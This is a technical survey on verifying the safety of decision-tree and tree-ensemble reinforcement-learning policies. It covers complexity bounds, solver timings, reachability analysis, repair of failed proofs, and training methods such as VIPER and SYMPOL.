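Random forests and boosted trees combine the votes of many trees and often predict better than one tree. To check whether any state in a region produces a given vote, a program can pick one leaf from each tree, intersect the leaves' boxes and count the votes. With k trees of m leaves each, there are m^k combinations, so the number of trees matters more for verification than their size.

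Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) worked out when this growth can be avoided in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*. They used parameterized complexity, which separates the effect of one quantity, such as the number of trees, from that of overall size. The table gives their results for checking whether the values of certain inputs guarantee the output.

| What stays small | Worst case | What it means in practice |
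|---|---|---|
| Nothing | coNP-complete | no guarantee on the running time |
| The size of each tree | still coNP-complete | pruning the trees does not help by itself |
| The number of trees | polynomial, but the exponent grows with the number of trees | two or three large trees are manageable |
| Both | exponential only in the number of trees | a few small trees are cheap, even with many inputs |

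The growing exponent is probably unavoidable, because a method without it would also solve other problems that experts believe cannot be solved efficiently. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are preferable to many shallow ones. Two trees with 385 leaves each give 148,225 combinations, whereas 30 trees with four leaves each give about 10^18. A good program can skip most of these combinations because many boxes do not overlap, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

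Bassan and colleagues show that for linear models, by contrast, the question is coNP-complete even when only two of them vote. One model can test whether a weighted sum is at least T and the other whether it is at most T, so both output "yes" only if the sum is exactly T. With yes-no inputs, deciding whether any inputs give that sum is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. This result depends on the inputs being discrete. If each input can take any value between 0 and 1, one linear program finds the answer, so two linear models that take positions and speeds as inputs remain easy to check.

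### Measured times

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues timed how long it took to answer the distance question on Pong for five randomly chosen states, each with seven variables. The calculation took just under 2.9 seconds per state for their 769-node tree. For a neural network they used Reluplex, which took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The tree's answers were also more precise, to within 0.00001 instead of 0.1.

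The gap is large, but the network's times come from one of the first dedicated verifiers for networks, and newer ones are much faster. Bastani and colleagues also trained this network separately instead of using the tree's teacher, because the teacher worked from pixels. The tree could be checked in less than 2.9 seconds. Its 385 leaves and seven variables require fewer than 3,000 interval comparisons, which a computer can do in a tiny fraction of a second, so most of the time was probably the overhead of the linear programs.

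Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object that the comparison used very different software for trees and for networks, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about the models. Katz and colleagues gave several solvers the same eight simple questions about two of the collision-avoidance networks. Z3 answered none of them within four hours, while Reluplex took between 2 and 93 seconds for each, so the choice of software alone made a difference of more than a hundredfold. The objection therefore undermines the measured ratio but not the argument from structure, because the limit of L·d comparisons for a tree holds for any software.

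Kohler and colleagues ran their own test with the same verifier throughout. For each task, they generated 500 random queries about whether any state in a random region leads to an action in a random set. In LunarLander, a meaningful query would be whether the policy ever pushes downwards when the craft is close to the ground. They reported times only for queries where the verifier proved that no such state exists. Verification took longer for networks that were larger or slower to run, the two measures they used as proxies for being hard to interpret.

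Kohler and colleagues left trees out because a tree would have needed different software. Their experiment therefore compares only small networks of different sizes, from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16, and cannot show whether trees are easier to check. Random regions may also be easier or harder to check than those an engineer would care about, and Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that designing queries to cover every risk is an open problem.

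Kohler and colleagues interpret their results as supporting a claim they attribute to Barceló and colleagues, that the computation needed to verify a network grows exponentially with its number of parameters. Barceló and colleagues prove a weaker result, NP-hardness, which means that no polynomial-time method handles every network unless P = NP. NP-hardness does not by itself imply exponential growth, and it concerns the hardest networks of each size, such as those that encode a difficult 3-SAT puzzle. Barceló and colleagues list this focus on the worst case as a limitation of their analysis.

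Nothing suggests that a network trained to balance a pole or avoid an aircraft has to resemble such a puzzle. Reluplex needed only about 1,240 splits per network to check the property about intruders ahead. But it ran out of time checking that another network of the same size, 300 units, never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Network size is therefore a poor guide to how long a proof will take, whereas the size of a tree puts a firm limit on the computation these checks need.

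## Proving safety over many steps

Checking single decisions is not enough to rule out accidents, because the harm often comes many steps after the mistake. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast for its brakes. By then no action can avoid the crash, so the fault lies in an earlier decision that may have looked harmless.

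A safety proof over many steps has to cover the policy and the environment together, so it needs equations for how the environment changes, known as the dynamics. Bastani and colleagues had no such equations for Atari Pong, so their proof that a tree never loses covers only a toy version of the game. According to Marzari and colleagues, most methods assume that the dynamics are known or closely approximated, while real systems face disturbances and conditions that change over time. A proof based on the equations applies to a real system only to the extent that they describe it accurately.

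### A small tree can run any program

Proving safety can be hard even when both the policy and the environment are simple. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) studied about the simplest dynamics possible: each action is a list of numbers that the environment adds to the state. They asked whether the system reaches a goal region without entering a forbidden one. For a limited number of steps, this problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Without a limit on steps, it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every tree.

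The proof of undecidability turns a computer program into a tree. It uses a two-counter machine, a minimal computer with two counters and a numbered list of instructions, which can still carry out any computation. The state holds the counters c₁ and c₂ and the number p of the current instruction. The tree tests p to find the instruction, and the leaf contains the changes to c₁, c₂ and p:

```
p = 5, "add 1 to c₁":              action (+1, 0, +1)
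p = 6, "if c₁ is 0, go to 2":      c₁ ≤ 0 ?
                                    ├─ yes: action (0, 0, −4)
                                    └─ no:  action (0, 0, +1)
p = 7, "stop":                     action (0, 0, −7)
```

Only a stop instruction brings p to 0, so an algorithm that could always decide whether p reaches 0 could also decide whether any program ever stops. That is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. The tree stays small, with at most 2n − 1 tests for a program of n instructions.

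Each step of this system is trivial to check, so all the difficulty comes from repetition. Like the NP-completeness result for networks, this result is about the worst case, and we have no reason to expect a tree that balances a pole to behave like a computer program. But it does rule out a general guarantee over many steps like the one that trees have for single decisions.

### Three proofs with a solver

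Bastani and colleagues proved three properties of tree policies, each under different assumptions.

In toy Pong, the claim is that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts. A formula can describe only a limited number of steps, so they used an inductive invariant, a condition that guarantees its own return. The condition is that the ball is in the upper half of the screen:

if the ball starts in the upper half, it is there again after at most t_max steps

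A proof about t_max steps covers an endless game because the same argument applies again after every return. The limit is t_max = 2·y_max/v_min, where y_max is the height of the screen and v_min is the lowest vertical speed. For a height of 20 and a minimum speed of 1 per step, t_max is 40 steps. This bound holds because the toy game has no friction and bounces preserve the vertical speed. The motion and the tree's decisions are both piecewise linear, so the solver Z3 needs no approximation. Each check took just under five seconds.

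Z3 found that the 31-node tree could miss a ball near the edge. Bastani and colleagues tried two fixes. One added a node to the tree, and the other kept the tree unchanged but widened the paddle from 8 units to 9. Z3 proved that neither version ever loses. Whether the original tree is safe therefore depends on the environment it runs in.

The CartPole proof has no invariant and covers ten steps, which last a fifth of a second in the standard task. It uses a linear approximation of the motion that is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. An agent that always pushes the same way drops the pole after about nine steps, so the proof rules out little more than the crudest failures.

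The third property is stability, meaning that the cart and pole come to rest in the centre after a small disturbance. A policy can get a full return just by keeping the pole up, and neither the network that Bastani and colleagues had trained for return nor the tree that copied it was stable. They therefore switched to the iterative linear quadratic regulator as the teacher, a classical control method that is stable near the upright position. The new tree has one test and two leaves, and each leaf holds a linear formula for the force instead of a fixed action.

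The proof relies on a Lyapunov function, a kind of artificial energy V(s) that is zero at rest, positive everywhere else and always falling as the system moves. If V has these properties throughout the region where V(s) ≤ ρ, every run that starts there ends at rest. An optimisation program took 3.9 seconds to find such a region containing every state whose four variables are all within 0.03 of zero. These states fill a box with about 13% of the volume of the standard start set. The calculation approximates the true motion with a degree-five polynomial.

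The calculation covers only the leaf that contains the resting state, so in effect it is a proof about a linear controller. The proof also has a gap. Bastani and colleagues count as stable every state that lies both in this leaf and in the region V(s) ≤ ρ, but the system could leave the leaf while V is still falling, and the other leaf's formula would then apply. The argument is complete only for a smaller region V(s) ≤ c that lies entirely inside the leaf.

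| Property | Policy | Time covered | Assumptions | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong: never loses | 31-node tree, after repair | unlimited | no friction, vertical speed at least 1 | under 5 s |
| CartPole: pole stays up | decision tree | 10 steps | linear motion | 1.5 s |
| CartPole: comes to rest | 3-node tree with linear leaves | unlimited | polynomial motion, start close to rest | 3.9 s |

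### Following sets of states

For their ten-step proof, Bastani and colleagues put all the steps into one formula, which grows with the number of steps. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) contrasts this with reachability analysis, which computes the set of states the system can reach after one stage, then starts the next stage from that set. These smaller problems are often easier to solve, but any error in one set carries over to the next.

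König and colleagues built a verifier of this type for axis-aligned trees. It represents the reachable states as a collection of boxes. Let S_i be the collection after i steps, R₁ to R_L the boxes that belong to the tree's leaves, and a_j the action in leaf j. One step is

S_{i+1} = Reduce( ⋃_{b ∈ S_i} ⋃_{j=1…L} { f̂(b ∩ R_j, a_j) } )

The verifier cuts each box b along the leaf boundaries, so that every piece has a single action. The advantage of axis-aligned trees is that these cuts are exact, because the overlap of two boxes is again a box. For each piece, the function f̂ then computes a box that contains every possible next state. Reduce deletes duplicates and any box inside another one with the same action. If no box leaves the safe set up to step n, the policy is safe for n steps.

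One tree for CartPole pushes the cart right if the pole's angular velocity ω is above 0 and left otherwise. At the start, ω lies between −0.05 and 0.05, so the verifier cuts the box of starting states in two at ω = 0. In the standard CartPole equations, one push changes ω by about 0.3. This moves the piece with positive ω to between −0.31 and −0.23, and the other to between 0.23 and 0.31. Neither piece contains 0, so the next step needs no cut. But that step moves both pieces back so that they contain 0 again, the first lying between −0.03 and 0.08, and the verifier has to cut each of them. If the number of boxes kept doubling every two steps, there would be 2^100 of them by step 200.

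Schilling and colleagues point out that a tree with ℓ leaves can produce up to ℓ^k sets in k steps. In their experience, the size of the tree matters less than how often a set lies across a decision boundary when the policy acts. They also note a disadvantage of trees, which can separate the parts of a set by choosing opposite actions on the two sides of a threshold. A typical neural controller keeps the set together because it outputs similar actions for similar states.

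The other difficulty is over-approximation. If the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees at every step, the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original, and the verifier starts the next step from that box. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. Specialists call this the wrapping effect.

On CartPole, König and colleagues measured a much smaller error, with a median excess per step of at most 0.02% of a box's width. This excess still matters over many steps, because a box that is slightly too large can cross a leaf boundary and produce an extra piece with a different action. To test this, they took the parts of the start set that led to the first violation, split each into 16 smaller boxes and verified those separately. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step at which the larger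 one had failed. Some of the failed CartPole proofs may therefore come from the verifier's imprecision and not from a fault in the tree.

As an alternative to boxes, the verifier can use zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of directions g₁ to g_m, and contains every point

c + λ₁g₁ + … + λ_m g_m, with each λ between −1 and 1

A linear step turns one zonotope exactly into another, so the rotating square would keep its true size. But cutting a zonotope usually leaves pieces that aren't zonotopes, and the verifier has to enclose each of them in a larger zonotope. König and colleagues used boxes for CartPole, where the trees switch actions often. They used zonotopes for MountainCarContinuous, a version of MountainCar in which the agent can choose any engine force within limits, because position and velocity are strongly linked there.

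### Between decisions and without a time limit

These methods check the state only when the policy acts, so they could miss a vehicle that leaves its safe corridor between two decisions and returns before the next check. Schilling and colleagues presented the first method that verifies tree policies in continuous time. It describes the motion between two decisions as a polynomial in time plus an interval that bounds the error. Evaluating this over the whole period covers every state along the way, and evaluating it at the end gives the set of possible states for the next decision.

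Their largest tree has 177 nodes and steers a simulated quadrotor with six state variables through a corridor. They proved it safe for all 30 decisions of the flight. The paper gives the time for this proof as 84 seconds in one place and 6.5 minutes in another. Earlier work had verified the neural controller that this tree imitates, but had to split the set of starting states into 16 parts, which took 10 to 59 minutes each. The two verifications used different software, so the difference in time can't be attributed to the policy class alone.

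A comparison on CartPole indicates how much the tree's structure can help a verifier. Schilling and colleagues also tried a general tool for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. It handled four of the 25 control periods and got stuck in the fifth, when it first had to split a set. Their own method, which follows only the branches a set can reach, completed the proof in under a minute.

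The CartPole tree in this test has five nodes. It pushes left if the pole leans left by more than 0.014 radians or turns left faster than about 0.2 radians per second, and pushes right otherwise. Within the 25 periods, the computed sets stopped containing any new combinations of angle and angular velocity. From then on the system can only repeat what the proof already covers, so the result holds forever: the pole never leans more than 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees. (The paper prints 0.06 degrees, but some of its start states already lean further than that.)

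König and colleagues could not prove any CartPole tree safe for even 200 steps, but they were trying to prove a different property. Schilling and colleagues proved only that the pole stays up, while standard CartPole also requires the cart to stay on the track. Their tree tests neither the cart's position nor its velocity, so nothing in it steers the cart back to the centre.

They also proved that a nine-node MountainCar tree reaches the top within 132 steps from start positions covering 30% of the standard range. A first attempt at a harder CartPole task, in which the pole starts hanging down, failed.

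### Retraining on failed proofs

A failed proof leaves the engineer with a policy that may be unsafe. Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree by hand, which is practical only for small trees with one obvious fault. König and colleagues automated the repair in a method they call VESPA (Verifiable Symbolic Policy Adaptation):

1. The verifier follows the boxes until one of them leaves the safe set.
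2. It traces the unsafe part of that box back through the recorded actions, ten steps for CartPole, because at the moment of failure it is too late to save the pole.
3. Ordinary reinforcement learning resumes, with half of the episodes starting in the traced-back regions and half in the usual start states.
4. The verifier checks the new tree. For CartPole, the new tree replaces the old one only if the verified number of steps is at least as high.

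To isolate the effect of the counterexamples, König and colleagues ran the same loop but started every episode from the usual start states. For CartPole, they measured how many of 200 steps were verified as safe. For MountainCarContinuous, they tried to prove that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every standard start position. They divided these positions into 16,384 small regions and measured the share of regions for which they had a proof.

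| | CartPole, with counterexamples | CartPole, without | MountainCarContinuous, with counterexamples | MountainCarContinuous, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 48 | 48 | 60 | 60 |
| Mean result before | 63.8 steps | 63.8 steps | 55.7% of regions | 55.7% of regions |
| Mean result after | at least 92.7 steps | at least 85.2 steps | 99.6% of regions | 99.2% of regions |
| Runs with a full proof | 0 | 0 | 53 | 46 |
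| Mean return, before and after | 496, 423 | 496, 477 | 84, 92 | 84, 92 |

On CartPole, retraining with counterexamples mainly sped up progress. Two rounds with them raised the mean number of safe steps to at least 85.1, a level that took ten rounds without them. The final comparison is less clear because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and 26 of the 48 without, so only a lower limit on the number of safe steps is known for those runs. In the 48 matched pairs, the run with counterexamples finished ahead 14 times and behind twice. The other 32 pairs were equal or impossible to rank.

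The starting value of 63.8 steps covers only some of the trees, because König and colleagues left out 13 training runs in which the verifier ran out of memory before reaching a result. The verification ran on an H200, a data-centre processor, and the trees were only seven levels deep, so memory is a serious limit even for a task with four state variables.

The deeper CartPole proofs came with a lower return. The median return after retraining was still 492, so most trees lost little and a minority lost a lot. König and colleagues suspect that the training set-up caused the loss, because retraining episodes ended at step 200 while the return is measured over 500 steps. If so, making the trees safer does not inherently lower their return.

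On MountainCarContinuous, safety and return improved together, as expected, because the reward favours reaching the top quickly. Most of the gain also appeared without counterexamples. Without them, further training with the verifier selecting the better trees produced a full proof in 46 of 60 runs. Failed proofs nearly always reflected real failures. In a separate check of the original trees, 98.6% of the regions without a proof contained a start from which the car missed the goal.

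Kresse and colleagues avoid retraining. Their controllers consist of Boolean lookup tables instead of trees, but like trees, they divide the state space into axis-aligned boxes with one action each. When a proof fails, their program searches backwards for boxes where a different action would avoid the danger and changes only the actions in those boxes. In a cruise-control task with two state variables, the program repaired all five controllers and proved that they never hit the car in front, however long they run. The controllers' mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as the most important remaining challenge. For policies that combine many trees, *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* describes a verifier that groups states into abstract ones.

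König and colleagues write that their CartPole proofs reach about nine times further than earlier ones. They compare against ten-step proofs, not against Schilling and colleagues' proof about the pole's angle, which holds for an unlimited number of steps. Marzari and colleagues observe that verification over many steps has no standard benchmarks. Even the published CartPole proofs differ in the property proved, the equations of motion and the trees, so the number of steps alone is not enough to rank the methods.

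### High return without safety

König and colleagues failed to prove six high-scoring CartPole trees safe. Return was not a guide to safety for these trees, and it did not even rank them by the number of verified steps. König and colleagues had trained 21 trees, including three of these six, with the method of Bastani and colleagues, and they found actual episodes that fail before step 200 for 20 of the 21.

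Such failures barely change the average return. For the tree with 12 failures in 100 million sampled starts, the mean return would fall by 0.00006 points out of 500 even if each failing episode had earned nothing. A tester would need to run about 25 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. Searching for failures this way is called falsification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a method that gives weaker guarantees than verification, although it is effective at finding bugs.

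A failed proof is not reliable evidence that a controller is unsafe. Kresse and colleagues tested a controller for a simulated car in 1,000 runs without a single unsafe event, but their verifier reported a possible violation after three steps. Changing the action in 39 boxes, which took 42 seconds, was enough to obtain a proof. The test runs had almost never visited several of those boxes. The original controller may have had rare faults there, or the verifier's sets may have been too large.

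## Is the gap in the model or in the training?

A proof of safety is of little use if the tree does its job badly, and on harder tasks trained trees often earn less than networks. For a fixed task and a fixed limit on tree size, the gap is the sum of two losses:

```
network's return − trained tree's return
  =  (network's return − best tree's return)        loss from the policy class
   + (best tree's return − trained tree's return)   loss from training
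```

An experiment usually measures only the total gap, because the return of the best possible tree is unknown. If any method finds a tree within the size limit that matches the network, the model class did not cause the gap. Showing that the class did cause it requires a proof that no such tree exists, since a search may miss a tree that exists. Without such a tree or proof, comparing training methods on the same class is still useful. If a new method raises the return of trees of the same size, at least that much of the earlier gap came from training.

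### Shallow networks that learn from deep ones

Bastani and colleagues attribute the gap to training, a view they take from *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013), which studied neural networks rather than trees. The task was to recognise phonemes, the sounds of speech, in a standard set of recordings. A network with three hidden layers and 12 million parameters had an error rate of 21.9%. A network with one hidden layer and the same number of parameters had an error rate of 23.1%, and a single-layer network with 180 million parameters did no better.

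Ba and Caruana then trained shallow networks to copy the output scores of nine deep networks instead of the original labels. The error rate fell to 21.6% with 12 million parameters and to 20.0% with 180 million, close to the 19.5% of the best single deep network. So the shallow class contained better models that training on the labels had not produced. A deep network's scores are easier to learn from than labels because they also show which wrong answers were nearly right.

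The finding does not hold everywhere. On small photographs, Ba and Caruana had to give their shallow networks a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, because networks without one did badly at any depth. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) repeated the image experiment with stronger teachers and equal numbers of parameters. This time the shallow students fell behind, and only students with several convolutional layers kept up. It is also less certain that the finding extends to trees, because a tree can need exponentially more space than a network to represent functions such as parity.

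On CartPole, at least, trees show the same pattern as the shallow networks. Bastani and colleagues trained a tree policy with fitted Q iteration, an older method that uses no teacher. After 200,000 episodes its return was only 104 out of 200. They got the full 200 from a tree with three nodes that was trained to copy a network.

### VIPER

The method that found it is called VIPER. It is a form of distillation, in which a simple student learns to copy a trained teacher, and it repeats five steps:

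1. Run the current policy for several episodes and record the states it visits. The teacher acts in the first round, and the latest tree acts in every later one.
2. Label each state with the action the teacher would take there.
3. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from this collection, picking each state with a probability proportional to the cost of a wrong action there.
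5. Fit a new tree to the training set with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in tests. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten episodes each.

The student has to visit the states itself because its mistakes take it to places where the teacher never goes. A slightly clumsy CartPole student lets the pole lean further than the teacher would, and it can only learn to recover if the training data include such states. An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, already collected data in this way but treated all states as equally important. VIPER adds the weight

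w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return that the teacher expects from state s, and Q(s, a) is the return if the agent first takes action a and the teacher then takes over. When the pole is nearly upright, the teacher can recover from either push, so the weight is close to zero. When the pole is about to pass 12 degrees, a wrong push ends the episode, and the weight equals all the reward still to come.

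A small example shows why agreement with the teacher is a poor guide to return. In a corridor task with 30 steps, the teacher walks left and takes a side exit worth 30 points. One student always walks left, so it agrees with the teacher in every state it visits except at the exit, which it walks past, and it earns nothing. Another student always walks right and disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, but it earns 29.5 points at the other end.

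Bastani and colleagues also prove that, after enough rounds, the student's return falls short of the teacher's by at most the number of steps times the average weighted error, plus a small term. DAGGER's bound has an additional factor, the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause. In CartPole this factor can be as large as the number of steps, because dropping the pole loses all later reward. VIPER's bound is therefore much better if the student is accurate in the critical states. However, the proof assumes a convex loss, which trees do not have, so the theorem motivates VIPER but does not guarantee its results.

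On Pong, the weights made a large difference. The table gives the smallest tree that reached each score:

| Pong score | VIPER, nodes | DAGGER, nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER and DAGGER had the same teacher and the same kind of tree, but DAGGER needed almost 8,000 nodes for perfect play and VIPER needed 769. DAGGER's result alone would overstate the size of tree required. Even 769 is only an upper limit, because a better method might find a smaller tree. On HalfCheetah, VIPER's tree achieved a return of 4,014, close to the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes.

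VIPER's weighting matters less when the trees have to be small. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams et al., 2024) compared VIPER with unweighted distillation for trees of depth 5 and 8. On CartPole, VIPER's average return was 457 against 446 at depth 5 and 480 against 476 at depth 8. On LunarLander, VIPER was slightly worse at both depths.

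### When the teacher is the wrong model to copy

A small tree that cannot copy the teacher may still be able to earn a good return in another way. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) introduces a task that separates the two abilities. A car drives 50 units along a road with three lanes. One lane is safe but gives 10% less reward, and the other two have potholes that each deduct 5 points. An expert weaves around the potholes and earns close to 50 points, but a tree needs many thresholds to do the same. A single leaf that always picks the safe lane earns about 45. VIPER's shallow trees imitated fragments of the weaving and hit potholes, so they scored much lower than 45.

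In this task, the size limit itself accounts for about 5 points of the loss, and the rest comes from imitation. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) describes a related problem, in which a student uses some of its few nodes to copy the teacher in states the student's own policy never reaches.

Topin and colleagues avoid both problems by making tree construction part of the task. Before each move, the agent can test whether a variable is above a threshold, for a small penalty. It sees only the upper and lower limits established by the tests so far, not the state itself. The same results always lead to the same next test or action, so any policy the agent learns is a decision tree, even if a deep network is used to learn it. On a production-planning task with seven yes-no variables, this method found trees about four levels deep, while VIPER's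 trees needed about six for practically the same reward. But the agent has to learn a longer and harder task, which is why Marton and colleagues consider the method suitable only for very simple problems.

### Soft trees and what hardening costs

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the parameters, each in the direction that improves the result. This does not work directly for an ordinary tree, because a slight shift of a threshold usually changes no decision at all. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained soft trees. Each node of a soft tree sends a state x partly down both branches, with the share

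p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ)))

going to one side and 1 − p to the other. Here β holds one weight per variable, φ is the threshold and α sets how sharp the transition is. The output blends all the leaves, and it changes smoothly with every parameter.

A soft tree is hard to read and doesn't divide the states into boxes, so Silva and colleagues harden it after training. Every node keeps only its most heavily weighted variable and sends each state entirely down one branch, and every leaf keeps only its most likely action. On CartPole, hardening barely changed the return, from 500 to 499.5. On LunarLander, the soft tree's return of 97.9 was slightly above their network's 87.7, but hardening reduced it to −88.

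The root of a soft CartPole tree that Marton and colleagues trained shows what gets lost. Its weighted sum is

−1.14x − 0.30v + 0.94θ + 0.11ω + 0.99

The cart's position x and the pole's angle θ have weights of similar size, and hardening discards one of them. When all four variables are zero and α is 1, the share p is 73%, so the output is 73% from one half of the tree and 27% from the other. After hardening, it comes from one half alone. Hardening does the same at every node below, and no further training corrects the result.

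### SYMPOL

Marton and colleagues presented a way around hardening at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Their method, SYMPOL, trains a hard, axis-aligned tree from the start. Each node keeps a score for every variable, tests the variable with the highest score, and computes

b = round( 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − τ))) )

where s is the value of that variable and τ the threshold. The result b is 1 if s exceeds τ and 0 if it is smaller, exactly as in an ordinary tree. The agent acts on these hard decisions.

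Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not adjust the parameters through it. SYMPOL therefore ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient. Suppose s is 0.4 above the threshold. The expression inside the brackets is then 0.60, which rounds to 1, and the tree acts on the 1. For the update, SYMPOL uses the slope of the unrounded curve, which is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. This approximation, known as a straight-through estimate, gives a direction in which to move the threshold.

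Trees are also less stable to train than networks, because a new test at the root can change every state's path through the tree. SYMPOL counters this by using more experience for each update as training goes on. It also uses a neural network to help estimate how good states are, but only during training.

In the main experiment, SYMPOL trained trees of depth 7 for one million steps. Marton and colleagues report the average return over 25 evaluations, five test episodes for each of five training runs. After redundant tests were removed, the trees had 50.5 nodes on average. The distilled trees averaged 60.3 nodes at depth 5 and 291.6 at depth 8.

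| Policy | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander | MountainCar (continuous) | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL tree | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
| Distilled tree, depth 5 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 |
| Distilled tree, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| Hardened soft tree | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 |
| Soft tree | 500 | −77 | −124 | −4 | −310 |
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |

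SYMPOL matches the network on CartPole and nearly matches it on MountainCar. It is clearly behind on Pendulum and far behind on LunarLander, which only the network solves.

The table also shows several failures of training. A method that may use depth 8 can also choose any tree of depth 7, yet the distilled trees of depth 8 scored 93 points less than SYMPOL on LunarLander and 531 less on Pendulum. At least that much of their gap to the network cannot come from the policy class. The soft trees also did worse than SYMPOL's hard trees on LunarLander and MountainCar, even though a soft tree with steep transitions and one variable per node can approximate any hard tree of the same depth as closely as desired.

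Networks can fail in training too. When Marton and colleagues switched to a less stable learning algorithm, the network's return on MountainCar dropped from 95 to 0, while SYMPOL still reached 58. The network's return of 95 with the more stable algorithm shows that it can represent a good policy for MountainCar.

The loss from conversion is the difference in return between the model during training and the final policy. It is expressed as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results. Values above 0.8 count as large. The average over the five tasks was 3.4 for distilled trees of depth 5, 2.5 for distilled trees of depth 8, 3.1 for hardened soft trees and −0.02 for SYMPOL.

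The figure for SYMPOL overstates the agreement because a value of −1.04 on MountainCar cancels positive values elsewhere. Its LunarLander trees scored −9 in validation and −57 in the final test, although nothing was converted in between. The network, which also needs no conversion, has a value of 1.2 on Pendulum. The measure therefore also reflects ordinary variation between evaluations. But this variation is small compared with the effect of distillation on LunarLander, where a network that scored 256 in validation became a tree that scored −150.

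Trees did better when the inputs were categories. On five small gridworlds with walls, doors and lava, SYMPOL's reward was within about 0.01 of the network's on four and higher on the fifth, at 0.95 versus 0.76.

### Direct search with policy gradients

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) uses gradients without passing them through the tree. Its method, DTPO, begins with a single leaf that picks every action with equal probability. In each round, it runs the current tree for 10,000 steps and calculates how the action probabilities in the visited states should change to raise the return. It then fits a completely new tree to the improved probabilities and keeps it if it improves the training objective. After 1,500 rounds, DTPO returns the best tree it has tested, with one fixed action per leaf.

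Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree. They also trained two kinds of network. DQN learns the value of each action and serves as VIPER's teacher, whereas PPO adjusts the policy directly, as DTPO does. These are six of the results, averaged over three training runs:

| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | DQN network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
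| CartPole, pole starts hanging down | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
| Pendulum, two torques only | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| FrozenLake, 8 × 8 grid | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Navigation in a 3D grid | 0.0 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

Neither method is best on every task. VIPER fails where its teacher fails, as in the 3D grid, and DTPO can get stuck in a mediocre policy. If we had only one of them, several of these tasks would seem to need more than 16 leaves. The Pendulum result also casts doubt on whether SYMPOL's −323 is the best a tree can do. VIPER's small trees came closer to the network even though they could apply only full torque left or right.

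When Vos and Verwer varied the limit on tree size and kept the best of six runs, four leaves were enough for near-optimal play on CartPole and 16 on Pendulum. The CartPole variant in which the pole starts hanging down took 64 to 128 leaves.

Both methods build each tree greedily with CART-style algorithms, which choose the best single test, then the best test within each branch, and never revise an earlier choice. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) identifies this greedy construction as a common cause of poor trees. Suppose the right action is to push right when exactly one of two variables exceeds 0.5. A tree with four leaves can represent this policy exactly. But if the states are spread evenly, any first test leaves both actions equally common on each side, so the correct threshold scores no better than any other. A greedy algorithm can therefore miss the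 four-leaf tree even with perfect labels and unlimited data.

### Optimal search

To find out what the best tree of a given size can earn, a method has to rule out all the others. OMDT, the method of Vos and Verwer from 2023, does this for tasks with a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. It describes the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers:

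```
maximise     Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)
such that    x is consistent with the task's transition probabilities
             x(s, a) = 0 unless the tree picks action a in state s
```

x(s, a) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less, and r(s, a) is the average reward for that action in that state. Integer variables describe the test at each node and the action at each leaf. As the solver runs, it tracks the best tree found so far and an upper limit on the total reward any tree could achieve. When the best tree's reward equals that limit, the solver has proved that the tree is optimal.

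One of these proofs concerns FrozenLake on a 4 × 4 grid, where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, but slips sideways on two moves out of three. No tree of depth 2 earns more than 0.37, while the best policy of any size earns about 0.54. The policy class causes all of this difference. A few more leaves remove it, since VIPER's trees with at most 16 leaves reach the goal in 74% of episodes, as often as the network does.

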